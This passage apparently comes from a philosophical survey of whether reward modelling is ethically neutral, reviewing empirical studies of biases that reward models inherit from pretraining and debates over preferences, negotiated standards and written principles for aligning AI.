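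A defender of Leike's claim can accept all this and reply that developers can change these choices by hiring other judges, rewriting the instructions, adding answers or using a different voting rule. *Differential Voting* (2026) supports this reply by showing that different loss functions implement different voting rules, so a developer can choose the rule openly. On this view, reward modelling works with whatever choices the developer makes.

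This is a good defence of the general method, but it doesn't apply to any particular reward model, because a developer can't train one without choosing the judges, the instructions and a rule for disagreements. A developer who leaves the rule at its default still selects Borda count, or something close to it. Lambert and colleagues therefore think the organisation that builds an application has to specify the ethics it used and answer for whose preferences it included and how it weighed them.

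The defence also depends on what counts as "enough feedback". A supporter of majority rule needs only votes on each pair. An egalitarian needs more, because with one comparison from each judge, developers can't tell a population that is indifferent between two answers from one split evenly between people with strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each judge can be enough, under fairly mild conditions. A utilitarian needs evidence of how strongly people feel, such as numerical ratings or perhaps the time they take to choose. Developers therefore need at least a rough idea of which ethical theory the reward should serve before they can tell whether they have the right feedback.

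## What trained reward models have been found to value, 2025–2026

Developers build a reward model from a base model, which is a language model that has already learned to predict text from a huge collection of writing, a stage called pretraining. They then adjust it to fit people's comparisons. Developers therefore don't have to teach the reward model English, but it may also keep values that the people making the comparisons never expressed. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested trained reward models to see what they rewarded.

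### Scoring every possible word

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested ten open reward models that did well on RewardBench, a public test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers. They had each model score every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Scoring every token ensured that they found each model's highest-scoring one-token answer. The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for the models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

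Two of the models came from the same developer. The one built on Gemma scored variants of "love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. Their lowest scores differed more. The Gemma-based model gave them to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model gave them mostly to fragments of code.

Asking for the worst thing didn't simply reverse the ranking. Many tokens scored badly as answers to both questions, and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. This needn't be inconsistent, because the score measures the quality of the reply, not of the thing it names, and "depends" may be a sensible reply to either question.

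The question's wording also affected how finely the models distinguished between answers. Scores varied more among positive words when the question asked for the best thing, and more among negative words when it asked for the worst, though only five of the ten models showed the second pattern. People similarly attend to attractions when asked which of two holidays they would prefer, and to drawbacks when asked which they would cancel, so they may choose and cancel the same holiday. Developers usually ask judges which answer is better, and Christian and colleagues suggest that this may leave reward models less sensitive to differences between bad answers.

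Most of the models also gave higher scores to common English words. When the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained in two to eight of the ten models, depending on the question. How often people write a word is poor evidence of whether they want the thing it names, so these scores probably came partly from pretraining.

### The same comparisons, different values

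Christian, Thompson and colleagues tested this explanation in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). They gave the ten models 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They then sorted the answers using two word lists from psychology. One list separates words of agency, which concern a person's own goals ("success", "freedom"), from words of communion, which concern relationships ("love", "friends"). The other covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

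For questions about the best thing, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than models built on Gemma did. For questions about the worst thing, both differences reversed. The differences were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which the researchers describe as medium-sized. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

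Results from the moral word list were less consistent. On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. Only the difference for care words clearly reversed when the question asked for the worst thing.

To find the source of the difference, the researchers compared the probabilities that the language models themselves, a small Llama and a small Gemma, gave to agency and communion nouns. They found the same pattern both in the versions that Meta and Google had trained to follow instructions and in the pretrained versions from before that training.

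They also worked out what reward would turn one language model into the other. When a developer trains a language model to earn a reward r, with the usual penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour, the new probability of an answer is proportional to the old probability times exp(r), if we choose suitable units for r. We can therefore work backwards from any two models:

r = ln(new probability / old probability) + a constant.

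Suppose Gemma answered "love" 40 per cent of the time and "freedom" 10 per cent, and Llama did the reverse. If the constant is 0, a reward that turned Gemma into Llama would give "freedom" ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and "love" ln ¼ ≈ −1.39. The researchers multiplied each word's log ratio by the average of its two probabilities, so that words neither model would use couldn't dominate the result. For the real models, "Freedom" scored highest among 85,517 tokens and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. The researchers repeated the comparison for 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time, and the gap generally grew with model size.

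This shows that the difference existed before anyone trained a reward model, but it doesn't show that human comparisons fail to remove it. So the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. As the models moved closer together, the Gemma-based model came to reward "choice" more and "neighbors" less, while the Llama-based model came to reward "families" more and "accuracy" less.

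When they used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a different dataset, the difference became small only at roughly 100,000. A third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, leaned towards communion more strongly than Gemma, and its gap with the others remained even at the largest amount of data. A large gap also remained between two outside reward models whose developers had used more than 630,000 comparisons. But their training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's language ability, and the method may have preserved the base model's values as well.

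These training runs are direct evidence about neutrality. If a reward model contained only what its judges wanted, two developers who used the same choices and the same procedure would get the same values. Here they got different values, which we can see without deciding whether freedom matters more than love. This is probably because the comparisons leave many values unspecified. Judges who choose between recipes or pieces of code don't show what they think is the greatest thing in the world, so the reward model's answer to that question depends partly on what it learned earlier.

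Choosing a base model affects which answers earn more reward, as choosing different judges would. But the choice isn't an ethical presupposition in the usual sense, because a developer can build on Llama without believing that freedom matters more than love. Ruth could pick Llama because it runs faster on her computer.

### How closely rewards fit the judges' choices

Reward models can also disagree with choices their judges did make. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied this in *SEAL*, using 160,800 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared a small open reward model trained partly on this dataset with an earlier version trained only on other data. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the answers for 19 features, and the researchers estimated how much each feature added to the reward.

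The earlier version gave harmless answers 0.85 points less than harmful ones, other features being equal. After training on the dataset, the model gave them 2.09 points more. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. So the judges' choices changed the rewards in the intended direction, but the model still rewarded some things that the developers hadn't set out to teach. It agreed with the judges as follows:

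| | Agreed after training | Disagreed after training |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed before training | 48% of pairs | 8% |
| Disagreed before training | 26% | 18% |

The trained model therefore gave more reward to the rejected answer in 26 per cent of pairs, including 8 per cent that the earlier version had ranked as the judges did. Where the model disagreed with the judges both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the judges only 34 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent where the model had agreed with them both times. Some of the judges' choices may have been careless, or the two answers may have been almost equally good. The two AI systems may also share a standard that the judges reject, and their agreement with each other doesn't show which explanation is right.

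Revel and colleagues also rewrote answers in a more positive tone, which made the reward model more likely to disagree with the judges. In ordinary data, tone and substance often go together, so people's choices may not show which they cared about. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a test around this problem in *Deep Value Benchmark*. Suppose Ruth repeatedly chooses formal assistants that avoid harm over informal ones that put justice first. She then chooses between an informal assistant that avoids harm and a formal one that puts justice first. If her earlier choices were based on avoiding harm rather than formality, she should take the informal one.

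Nine language models read 5, 20 or 40 such choices and predicted the next one. They followed the value only 30 per cent of the time on average, and more examples made almost no difference. The figure fell to 25 per cent when the researchers asked them to reason step by step.

But Ruth's earlier choices fit both explanations equally well, so they can't show on their own that a model was wrong to go by formality. As with the promise and the cake, we need a further assumption, here that people's choices express values more often than tastes in style. The stronger result is that the models reached only 33 per cent when the researchers told them to go by the value. Human volunteers correctly matched options to values and styles in 98 per cent of trials, but they had been told which values and styles to look for, so their score shows that the options were clear, not how well people would do at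 the models' task. The benchmark tests language models that read examples in a prompt, so it doesn't show how a reward model trained on thousands of such choices would behave.

### Whose opinions earn rewards

Even if a reward model matches its judges' preferences well, other people may rank things differently. Christian and colleagues (2025) compared ten reward models with EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had made about 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and ideas. The average rank correlation between models and users (Kendall's τ) was 0.29. A model and the users would order two randomly chosen items the same way about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Two models would agree about 78 per cent of the time. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first and one ranked "Sports bra" first. The users ranked "Universe" first, but its average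 rank among the models was 320th.

The website's users are volunteers who may not be typical of the public. They also saw pictures and said which item they personally ranked higher, so their task differed slightly from the models'. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used better samples of opinion, including 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. Elle recorded the rewards that seven open models gave to each possible answer, turned these into percentages, and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

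Suppose the answers are "agree", "neither" and "disagree", with rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Dividing exp(r) for each answer by the sum of exp(r) for all three gives 58, 21 and 21 per cent. If a group's answers split 30, 30 and 40 per cent, its members would have to move an average of 0.46 steps along the scale to match those percentages. The largest possible distance is 2 steps, so Elle's measure of alignment would be 1 − 0.46/2 = 0.77.

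Overall alignment with people depended mainly on the model. In a second dataset, of conversations with chatbots, alignment with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. But the models tended to match the same groups best. Rankings of the survey groups by alignment had an average correlation of 0.67 between models. The models came closest to people in the American South with less formal education, and matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views less closely.

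This pattern may come partly from the measure. A model that gave every answer the same reward would produce an even split, which is fairly close to the opinions of any divided group. If people with strong political views are less evenly divided in their answers, any model whose rewards differ little between answers will look further from them, even if it has learned nothing about politics.

Elle also tried to steer the models towards particular groups by describing a group member before the question, telling the model to answer as one, or adding a survey question that revealed the person's group. The effects were small, and most models matched the target group better without the added text. So if a reward model's scores don't reflect what Carl would like, describing him in the prompt probably won't help much, and the developer may need to collect comparisons from people like him. Elle gathered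 most of the data between July and September 2024 and used one question format in the main experiments, so newer models or other formats might respond better.

### Groups and stereotypes

One of the ten models in the 2025 word search scored about 128,000 tokens on how well they named the greatest thing ever, and it gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score. EloEverything's users ranked "Black people" around 200th of some 7,500 items, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. Christian and colleagues think this may be because words for minority groups often appear in hateful answers, which judges reject, so the reward model learns to penalise the words as well as the hatred.

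A search over answers of two or three tokens supports this. For one model, "Jews" was among the lowest-scoring answers both when the question asked for the greatest thing and when it asked for the worst. A model that had learned hostility to Jews would presumably give the word a high score as an answer to the second question, so the scores look more like avoidance of the subject. Judges who only wanted to discourage insults could have caused this avoidance unintentionally. It could still do harm if chatbots trained on such rewards learned not to mention these groups.

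Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested reward models on safety, moral norms and social bias in *Misaligned by Reward*. The first version covered five reward models and two chat models used as reward models, and the best score on moral norms was about 70 per cent. The current version, retitled *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, covers 27 models, and the leading ones chose the action that followed the norm in 88 to 95 per cent of cases. Learning from comparisons therefore did not make the earlier low scores inevitable.

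Stereotypes proved more persistent. One test contains pairs of sentences such as one calling an Arab man a pacifist and one calling him a probable terrorist. A leading model called Skywork-8B looks almost unbiased if we count all the pairs together, but this changes when we separate them by subject:

| Subject | Share of pairs where the stereotype earned more reward |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 51% |
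| Gender | 64% |
| Profession | 58% |
| Race | 43% |
| Religion | 40% |

Of the 16 models in the study trained specifically as reward models, 12 favoured gender stereotypes and none favoured the opposite. Base model family was a better predictor than RewardBench rank of which models avoided racial and religious stereotypes, which fits the evidence that values carry over from pretraining.

The results also depended on the test. ArmoRM-8B favoured gender stereotypes in about two-thirds of the pairs, but chose almost evenly in another test that only swapped male and female words. Another model, InternLM2-7B, preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant stereotyped one in 56 per cent of pairs. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an instruction to continue the text, the share fell to about 13 per cent. A single bias figure for a reward model may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model.

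These tests rely on ethical standards of their own. In one set of questions based on utilitarianism, the correct answer is the more pleasant of two situations, but someone who values other things besides pleasure could reject that answer. Likewise, a reward model that accurately reproduced the choices of prejudiced judges would fail the test for stereotypes while still being content-neutral. Most people would consider it a worse reward model, but only by assuming that prejudice shouldn't count.

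### Small models and artificial questions

Most of the reward models in these studies are small, and all are public. In 2025 Christian and colleagues noted that no major AI company had released a reward model, so outsiders can't check whether the ones behind commercial chatbots have the same biases. Companies may train theirs on far more comparisons, which could reduce the influence of pretraining. But the difference between Llama and Gemma grew with model size, so we can't assume larger models would be free of it.

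Few users ask a chatbot to name the greatest thing ever in one word, and a preference that appears in such questions may have little effect elsewhere. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested this in language models, which show fairly consistent preferences when researchers make them choose between two outcomes. Some value people of certain nationalities above others. Direct encouragement could change the quality of the models' work on realistic tasks, but the paper concludes that preferences in the choice tests shouldn't be taken as evidence of what motivates the models elsewhere. Reward models differ because developers use their scores directly in training, but Ghazaryan and Dönmez didn't train chatbots with the reward models they tested, so they can't say how much of the bias would reach users.

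Finding bias in existing models doesn't prove that nobody could build a neutral one. In the controlled runs, more comparisons reduced the gap between Llama and Gemma, and perhaps enough of them would make the choice of base model irrelevant. But even if all base models led to the same rewards, those rewards might come from a bias shared by models pretrained on similar text, rather than from the judges. A developer could check by asking the judges new questions and seeing whether the reward model had predicted their answers. This would show whether the rewards matched those judges' values, but the developer would still have had to choose the judges.

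## Preferences or stated normative standards, 2020–2026

Developers could write down the standards a machine should meet and defend them openly, instead of having it learn values from judges. But they would then have to choose the standards. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asked how people who disagree about ethics could choose them fairly.

### Loading values later

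Some engineers hope to build a machine that can follow any values and to decide on the values afterwards. Gabriel calls this the "simple thesis" and doubts it. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise total reward, which suits ethical theories, such as utilitarianism, that tell people to maximise something. It is harder to use for theories that say people only need enough of certain goods, or that rights limit what anyone may do. Abel and colleagues' later proofs about Markov rewards support him for some goals of this kind, although designers can often avoid the problem by including more information in the state.

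Learning from examples also requires a choice of values. A machine could imitate a moral expert or learn from data about many people, or developers could let many artificial agents compete and keep the ones that behave best. Someone has to pick the expert, the data or the winners. If a town trains an assistant on everything its residents do, the data will include Carl buying up his neighbour's debts, and leaving that out would be an ethical decision.

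Gabriel also distinguishes six things that people may mean by an "aligned" machine. Suppose Ruth tells a gardening robot to get rid of everything that is eating her lettuces:

| The robot follows her | What it does |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Kills the slugs and also next door's rabbit |
| Expressed intentions | Kills the slugs but takes the rabbit home |
| Revealed preferences | Uses slug pellets, because she has always bought them |
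| Informed preferences | Avoids the pellets, because she would hate to learn that they poison hedgehogs |
| Interests | Keeps poison away from her food, even if she knows the risk and doesn't mind it |
| Values | Considers the hedgehogs for their own sake, if her morality or her society's requires it |

He favours values, because moral principles can combine the other aims. For example, the robot might follow Ruth's instructions unless that would harm someone else. But people disagree about such principles, so he still needs a way to choose them.

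### Fair procedures

Gabriel doesn't think the answer is to find the true moral theory. Even someone who had found it couldn't convince everybody, and building it into a powerful machine would impose it on the rest. He looks instead for principles that people can accept as fair despite their other disagreements, and considers these ways to find them:

- Overlapping consensus. People endorse the same principles for different reasons. Some support human rights because they think life is sacred, and others because rights promote welfare.
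- A veil of ignorance. Following Rawls, we ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own position or moral beliefs.
- Social choice. People vote on principles, or a rule combines their separate views.

The procedures can disagree. Suppose a town clinic can run its AI system under one of two policies. Policy P gives 90 residents a benefit of 10 each and the other 10 nothing, while policy Q gives everyone a benefit of 4. If residents vote for the policy that benefits them more, P wins by 90 to 10. Harsanyi's observer also picks P, because its average benefit is 9, compared with 4 for Q. Rawls's parties protect whoever ends up worst off, so they pick Q. Supporters of each procedure can say that it treats the residents as equals, so requiring equal treatment isn't enough to choose between the procedures.

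Equal treatment is itself an ethical standard. Gabriel says that these approaches start from the conviction that people are free and equal, which someone who wants priests or experts to rule would reject. He also thinks developers may need to build in constraints against an oppressive practice even if most people in a society support it. And because past societies accepted serious injustices, he wants a procedure that can cope with widespread moral error. But we can't recognise such an error if our only standard is what the procedure approved.

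Procedural fairness is still neutral in a limited way, because people don't have to agree on *why* a principle is right. A religious believer and a utilitarian can both support a ban on torture. But how much they agree depends on what each takes the principle to mean. Gabriel cites a 2019 review in which Anna Jobin and colleagues found that 84 documents on AI ethics converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. The documents differed over how to interpret these words and whom they applied to. Private companies wrote the largest share, and few came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America.

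### Four theses about preferences

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want people to agree on standards, but they reach that conclusion by criticising preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* they divide preferentism into four theses, and they note that few researchers need hold all of them:

| Thesis | Objection | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| People approximately maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent | People make systematic mistakes, leave some options unranked, and have reasons that a ranking omits | Model how people judge options and weigh their values |
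| Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should hold AI to that standard | Rationality doesn't require a complete ranking, and the theory doesn't settle which preferences are acceptable | Build systems that rank options only within a task, and that can reason about norms |
| An AI aligned with one person satisfies that person's preferences | Preferences change and conflict, and some are unacceptable | Use standards for the system's role, such as being a good assistant |
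| An AI aligned with many people satisfies their combined preferences | The preferences developers collect may not measure welfare or what people think right | Let the people affected agree on standards for each kind of system |

Their objection to complete rankings is partly logical. Suppose a woman must choose between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a prosperous one without political freedom. She may find neither better, but that needn't mean they are equally good. If they were, losing £100 by choosing one would make the other better, and it may not.

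Defenders of expected utility warn that others can exploit such a person. Because she has no preference between staying and leaving, she might swap staying for leaving, and then leaving for staying with £100 less. She would have lost £100 through two swaps she had no reason to refuse. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen found a rule that prevents this loss. If she never accepts an option worse than one she has already turned down, she will refuse the second swap, because she could have stayed with all her money. So she can avoid the loss without inventing an exchange rate between freedom and security.

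Her preferences aren't enough to guide an assistant, because she has none about the main question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant would help her understand the choice without claiming to know which option is best. It would also put her deeper values before her momentary requests, let those values change without manipulating them, and respect other people. If Carl asked such an assistant to ruin his neighbour, it might try to dissuade him, or refuse.

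They argue that companies already train models on standards of this kind, whatever the companies call the method. A contractor who picks the more helpful of two answers is applying a standard, not reporting which answer she wants for herself, just as a dog show judge needn't want to own the winner. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adopts this reading and adds that the standard stays as it was when the data were collected, while people and the world continue to change. If this reading is right, developers who tell contractors what to look for have already stated a normative standard. Leike's claim that the method is agnostic about ethics would then apply only before the developers write those instructions.

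The distinction also affects how we combine people's answers. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Their answers are good evidence about what users would enjoy, but not about whether the chatbot should reproduce the stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. For judgements about harm, they suggest giving more weight to the people it would affect, partly because those people know more about it.

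### How common preferentism is

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart and colleagues checked whether AI researchers treat values as preferences. They began with four influential papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept 94 centrally about value alignment. At least two team members read each paper. They found that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences in their place, and 87 per cent used utility maximisation in some form. Only 9 per cent treated principles as the basis of values, and 91 per cent didn't name a specific group whose values the AI should follow.

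Preferences are probably less common in the field than in this sample. The four starting papers include Christiano and colleagues' work on learning from human preferences and two papers on training language models with human feedback. Researchers who avoid such methods have less reason to cite these papers. The figures are therefore better evidence about the literature on learning from feedback than about research on AI and values in general.

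Some of the figures are also uncertain because the readers disagreed. On whether a paper defined values, pairs of readers gave the same answer about 75 per cent of the time. But if two readers each answered "no" at random for 79 per cent of papers and "yes" for the rest, they would agree on

0.79² + 0.21² ≈ 0.67,

or 67 per cent. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

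| Question | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Are values preferences or principles? | 85.5% | 0.47 |
| Does the paper use utility maximisation? | 84.2% | 0.37 |
| Does the paper define values? | 75.1% | 0.22 |
| Is there one basic value or several? | 54.0% | 0.22 |
| Are values static or changing? | 51.0% | 0.13 |

Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85 per cent, but the figures for their 15 questions average about 70 per cent. They discussed some disagreements and left others unresolved, which may explain part of the difference. Kappa can be low simply because one answer is very common, so we can still accept that most of these papers left values undefined. Their finding that 53 per cent treated values as static is much weaker.

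They go further and claim that anyone who aligns models by optimising preferences is committed to believing that values are individual, static and reducible to a single scale. But using a method doesn't commit a researcher to a theory of value, even though the method may leave out much of what she values. She may use a reward model because it works well for summarising documents, while believing that friendship and justice can't be measured on one scale.

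### Preferences about morality

A defender of preferences can reply that people can prefer anything, including that a machine act morally. Ruth may want her assistant to tell her the truth even when a lie would please her more. If we count such preferences, we can't fairly complain that preferences leave out honesty or justice.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people have preferences of this kind, but object that a ranking leaves out the reasons behind it. Suppose Ruth and a friend both prefer a library to a car park. Ruth cares about reading, while her friend only wants less traffic. If the town proposes closing the whole street to cars instead of building the library, they may disagree, and we couldn't have predicted this from their shared preference for the library. A defender can reply that a ranking of *every* possible plan would have shown the difference. That seems right, but nobody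 could collect such a ranking. So the objection is good against inferring people's values from a limited set of comparisons, but weaker against using preferences to express values we already know in full.

A machine meant to satisfy people's preferences can also change them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that people form preferences partly through interaction, and short-term wishes and long-term commitments may conflict, so it is unclear which should have authority. If a landscaping assistant talks Ruth into liking gravel because gravel is cheap to supply, her new preference is easy to satisfy. Satisfaction alone can't distinguish this assistant from one that helped her think about what she wanted. A defender of satisfaction as the standard could count only the preferences she had beforehand, but then the assistant could never help her change her mind for good reasons.

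### Who agrees to the standards

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want all relevant stakeholders to negotiate the stated standards, which resembles the view of some contractualist philosophers that acceptable principles are those nobody could reasonably reject. But someone has to decide who is relevant and what happens if the talks fail. Suppose everyone on Carl's street must agree before a shared assistant gets a rule. Carl can veto a rule that forbids the assistant to help ruin his neighbour, and the neighbour can veto a rule that allows it. If neither gives way, the outcome depends on the assistant's default behaviour. Contractualists can answer that Carl's veto isn't reasonable, but that is a judgement about his reasons, and the negotiation was supposed to help settle such judgements.

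The defender of preferences may add that agreement is only another preference, this time about rules. But people who negotiate can give each other reasons and change their minds, whereas a program that adds up their first answers doesn't let them do this. If they still disagree, they have to vote or let bargaining power decide, and the problems of combining preferences return.

*Position* (2026), a response that urges developers to align AI with people's aspirations rather than their flaws, shares Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' rejection of preferentism but objects that negotiators with bad values may get the procedure to endorse those values. It proposes a fixed moral minimum that no negotiation can remove, and acknowledges that this would exclude many preferences people actually have. The minimum would protect Carl's neighbour even on a street full of haters. The paper does not claim that the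 minimum is neutral, so supporters of the proposal have to defend the minimum itself.

Roles don't settle the matter either. Helping Carl call in an old debt might be bad behaviour for a friend but proper conduct for a debt collector. If an assistant's standards depend on its role, what happens to the neighbour may depend on whether the company sold Carl a companion or a collection service. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that society should also decide which roles to allow, but this requires further ethical judgements.

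Even a good negotiation takes time and organisation, and Li (2026) warns in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that the quality of alignment could depend on which communities have the means to take part. Li also notes that standards can differ within one workplace. Nurses may focus on holistic care and patient advocacy and doctors on accurate diagnosis and treatment, although both follow the same broad principles of medical ethics. A hospital that averages their answers may get a standard that suits neither group.

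### Richer models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* proposes "thick models of value", which would record more than a ranking, including why someone holds a value, how it supports other values, and how it relates to shared norms. If Ruth asks for advice about her health, the assistant should be able to find out that she wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. If she spends hours scrolling through social media, the model shouldn't record scrolling as one of her values, because she may be looking for friendship.

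The proposal is meant to avoid imposing any particular vision of flourishing. It compares a thick model to a grammar, which restricts how people form sentences but not what they say. Yet the model has to separate "legitimate values", such as love, responsibility and community, from tastes, fads and addictions, whereas a grammar doesn't exclude a sentence because it expresses a craving. Suppose a man has thought carefully about his life and still wants to spend it scrolling. If the model records this as a value, it stays neutral about content but may have trouble distinguishing him from an addict who defends his habit. If it excludes the wish, it relies on a view about what is worth wanting.

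Carl's malice raises the same difficulty. *Full-Stack Alignment* suggests considering both what most people would accept as a legitimate value and which changes of mind people would endorse on reflection. Most people wouldn't accept ruining Carl's neighbour as a legitimate value, but he may endorse it however long he reflects, so the designers have to decide which test matters more.

They make a similar criticism of theories that correct preferences for misinformation or addiction, which they say depend on an idea of proper correction from outside the theory. The criticism seems fair, and it applies to thick models as well. A thick model may be neutral between many ways of living, such as a life of contemplation and a life of adventure, but it isn't neutral about what kind of thing a value is or which influences corrupt people's values.

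### Values that evolution shaped

Preferences and negotiated standards both depend on what people already care about. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, ask what follows if natural selection gave us reason to distrust that. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Richard Joyce, a person believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that someone gave her a pill designed to make her believe it. Her belief may still be true, but she no longer has a good reason to hold it. An evolutionary debunking argument applies this to values:

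- Natural selection strongly shaped some or all of our values.
- Natural selection favours whatever helps creatures to reproduce, whether or not it matches the truth about ethics.
- So we have no good reason to trust the values it shaped.

If Carl wants his neighbour ruined as revenge, his taste for retribution may exist because it helped his ancestors. A preferentist could answer that Carl's wish can't be mistaken in this way because it isn't a belief about ethics. But "machines ought to satisfy people's preferences" *is* a claim about ethics, and the argument casts as much doubt on it as on "machines ought to be honest". Dale and Saad point out that the most ambitious version of the argument would even undermine an instruction to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, because choosing that instruction is also a judgement about values. That version would leave us with no values to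 give a machine, so it can't be a reason to choose written standards over preferences.

Narrower debunking arguments are more useful. Some philosophers try to debunk only retribution, or only the habit of favouring our own species, and someone who accepts their arguments can correct those values by relying on other values. People who think that moral facts depend on our attitudes may be less worried by debunking. By analogy, humans might have had different rules of etiquette if they had evolved differently, but that doesn't make our present rules mistaken. Dale and Saad add that a debunking argument needn't be correct to matter, because an AI system might find it convincing and change its values.

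They suggest that the right target may depend on how much a system can affect. Aligning a personal assistant with Ruth's preferences may be fine if its decisions affect only her, but a system that could shape the whole future shouldn't follow one person's whims. They favour a "parliamentary" approach to uncertainty about ethics. Gabriel describes a model of this type, in which people estimate how likely different moral theories are to be true and judge their options accordingly. He objects that people with different estimates would still have to convince each other.

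### Writing values down and learning them

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues for fixing some standards before a machine is deployed, and uses transitivity as an example. If Ruth says that she prefers a garden to gravel, and gravel to a bare yard, the program infers that she prefers a garden to a bare yard. She is never asked about that pair, so the program can't record a cycle. This saves time and probably gives the right answer for gardens. But if she would have answered the other way, her inconsistency goes unrecorded, and no one learns which answer she would give up. According to the article, broad agreement on axioms of this kind can be expected, which seems plausible for transitivity, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject completeness. Agreement on such axioms still wouldn't determine Ruth's or Carl's aims.

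Developers have also written substantive standards in ordinary language. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and the company then trains it on the revisions. *Full-Stack Alignment* groups this method with OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how OpenAI's models should behave, under the name "values-as-text". It objects that such text leaves open what a value is and how different values fit together. A moderation system might ban members of a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed, because the rule against slurs didn't mention that case. The developer can add an exception, but will need others as new cases arise.

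Using written rules also relies on learning, because the model has to interpret them. A model told to avoid harm gets its idea of harm partly from its earlier training, and the tests of reward models built on Llama and Gemma suggest that different base models may lead to different priorities. Learning from comparisons also relies on writing, because judges usually have instructions. Smart and colleagues quote the OpenAI researchers who trained GPT-3 with human feedback as saying that they had aligned it to a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, rather than to human values in general.

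Even so, writing a standard down makes it easier to dispute. If a company publishes a rule that its assistant may help creditors but not people seeking revenge, Carl can object to the exception and his neighbour can ask how the assistant will tell the difference. With only a reward model, they would have to infer the rule from thousands of scores. Even with the published rule, they would need evidence that the assistant follows it. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives based on the company's claim that Constitutional AI was value-aligned, although nobody had independently evaluated the approach.
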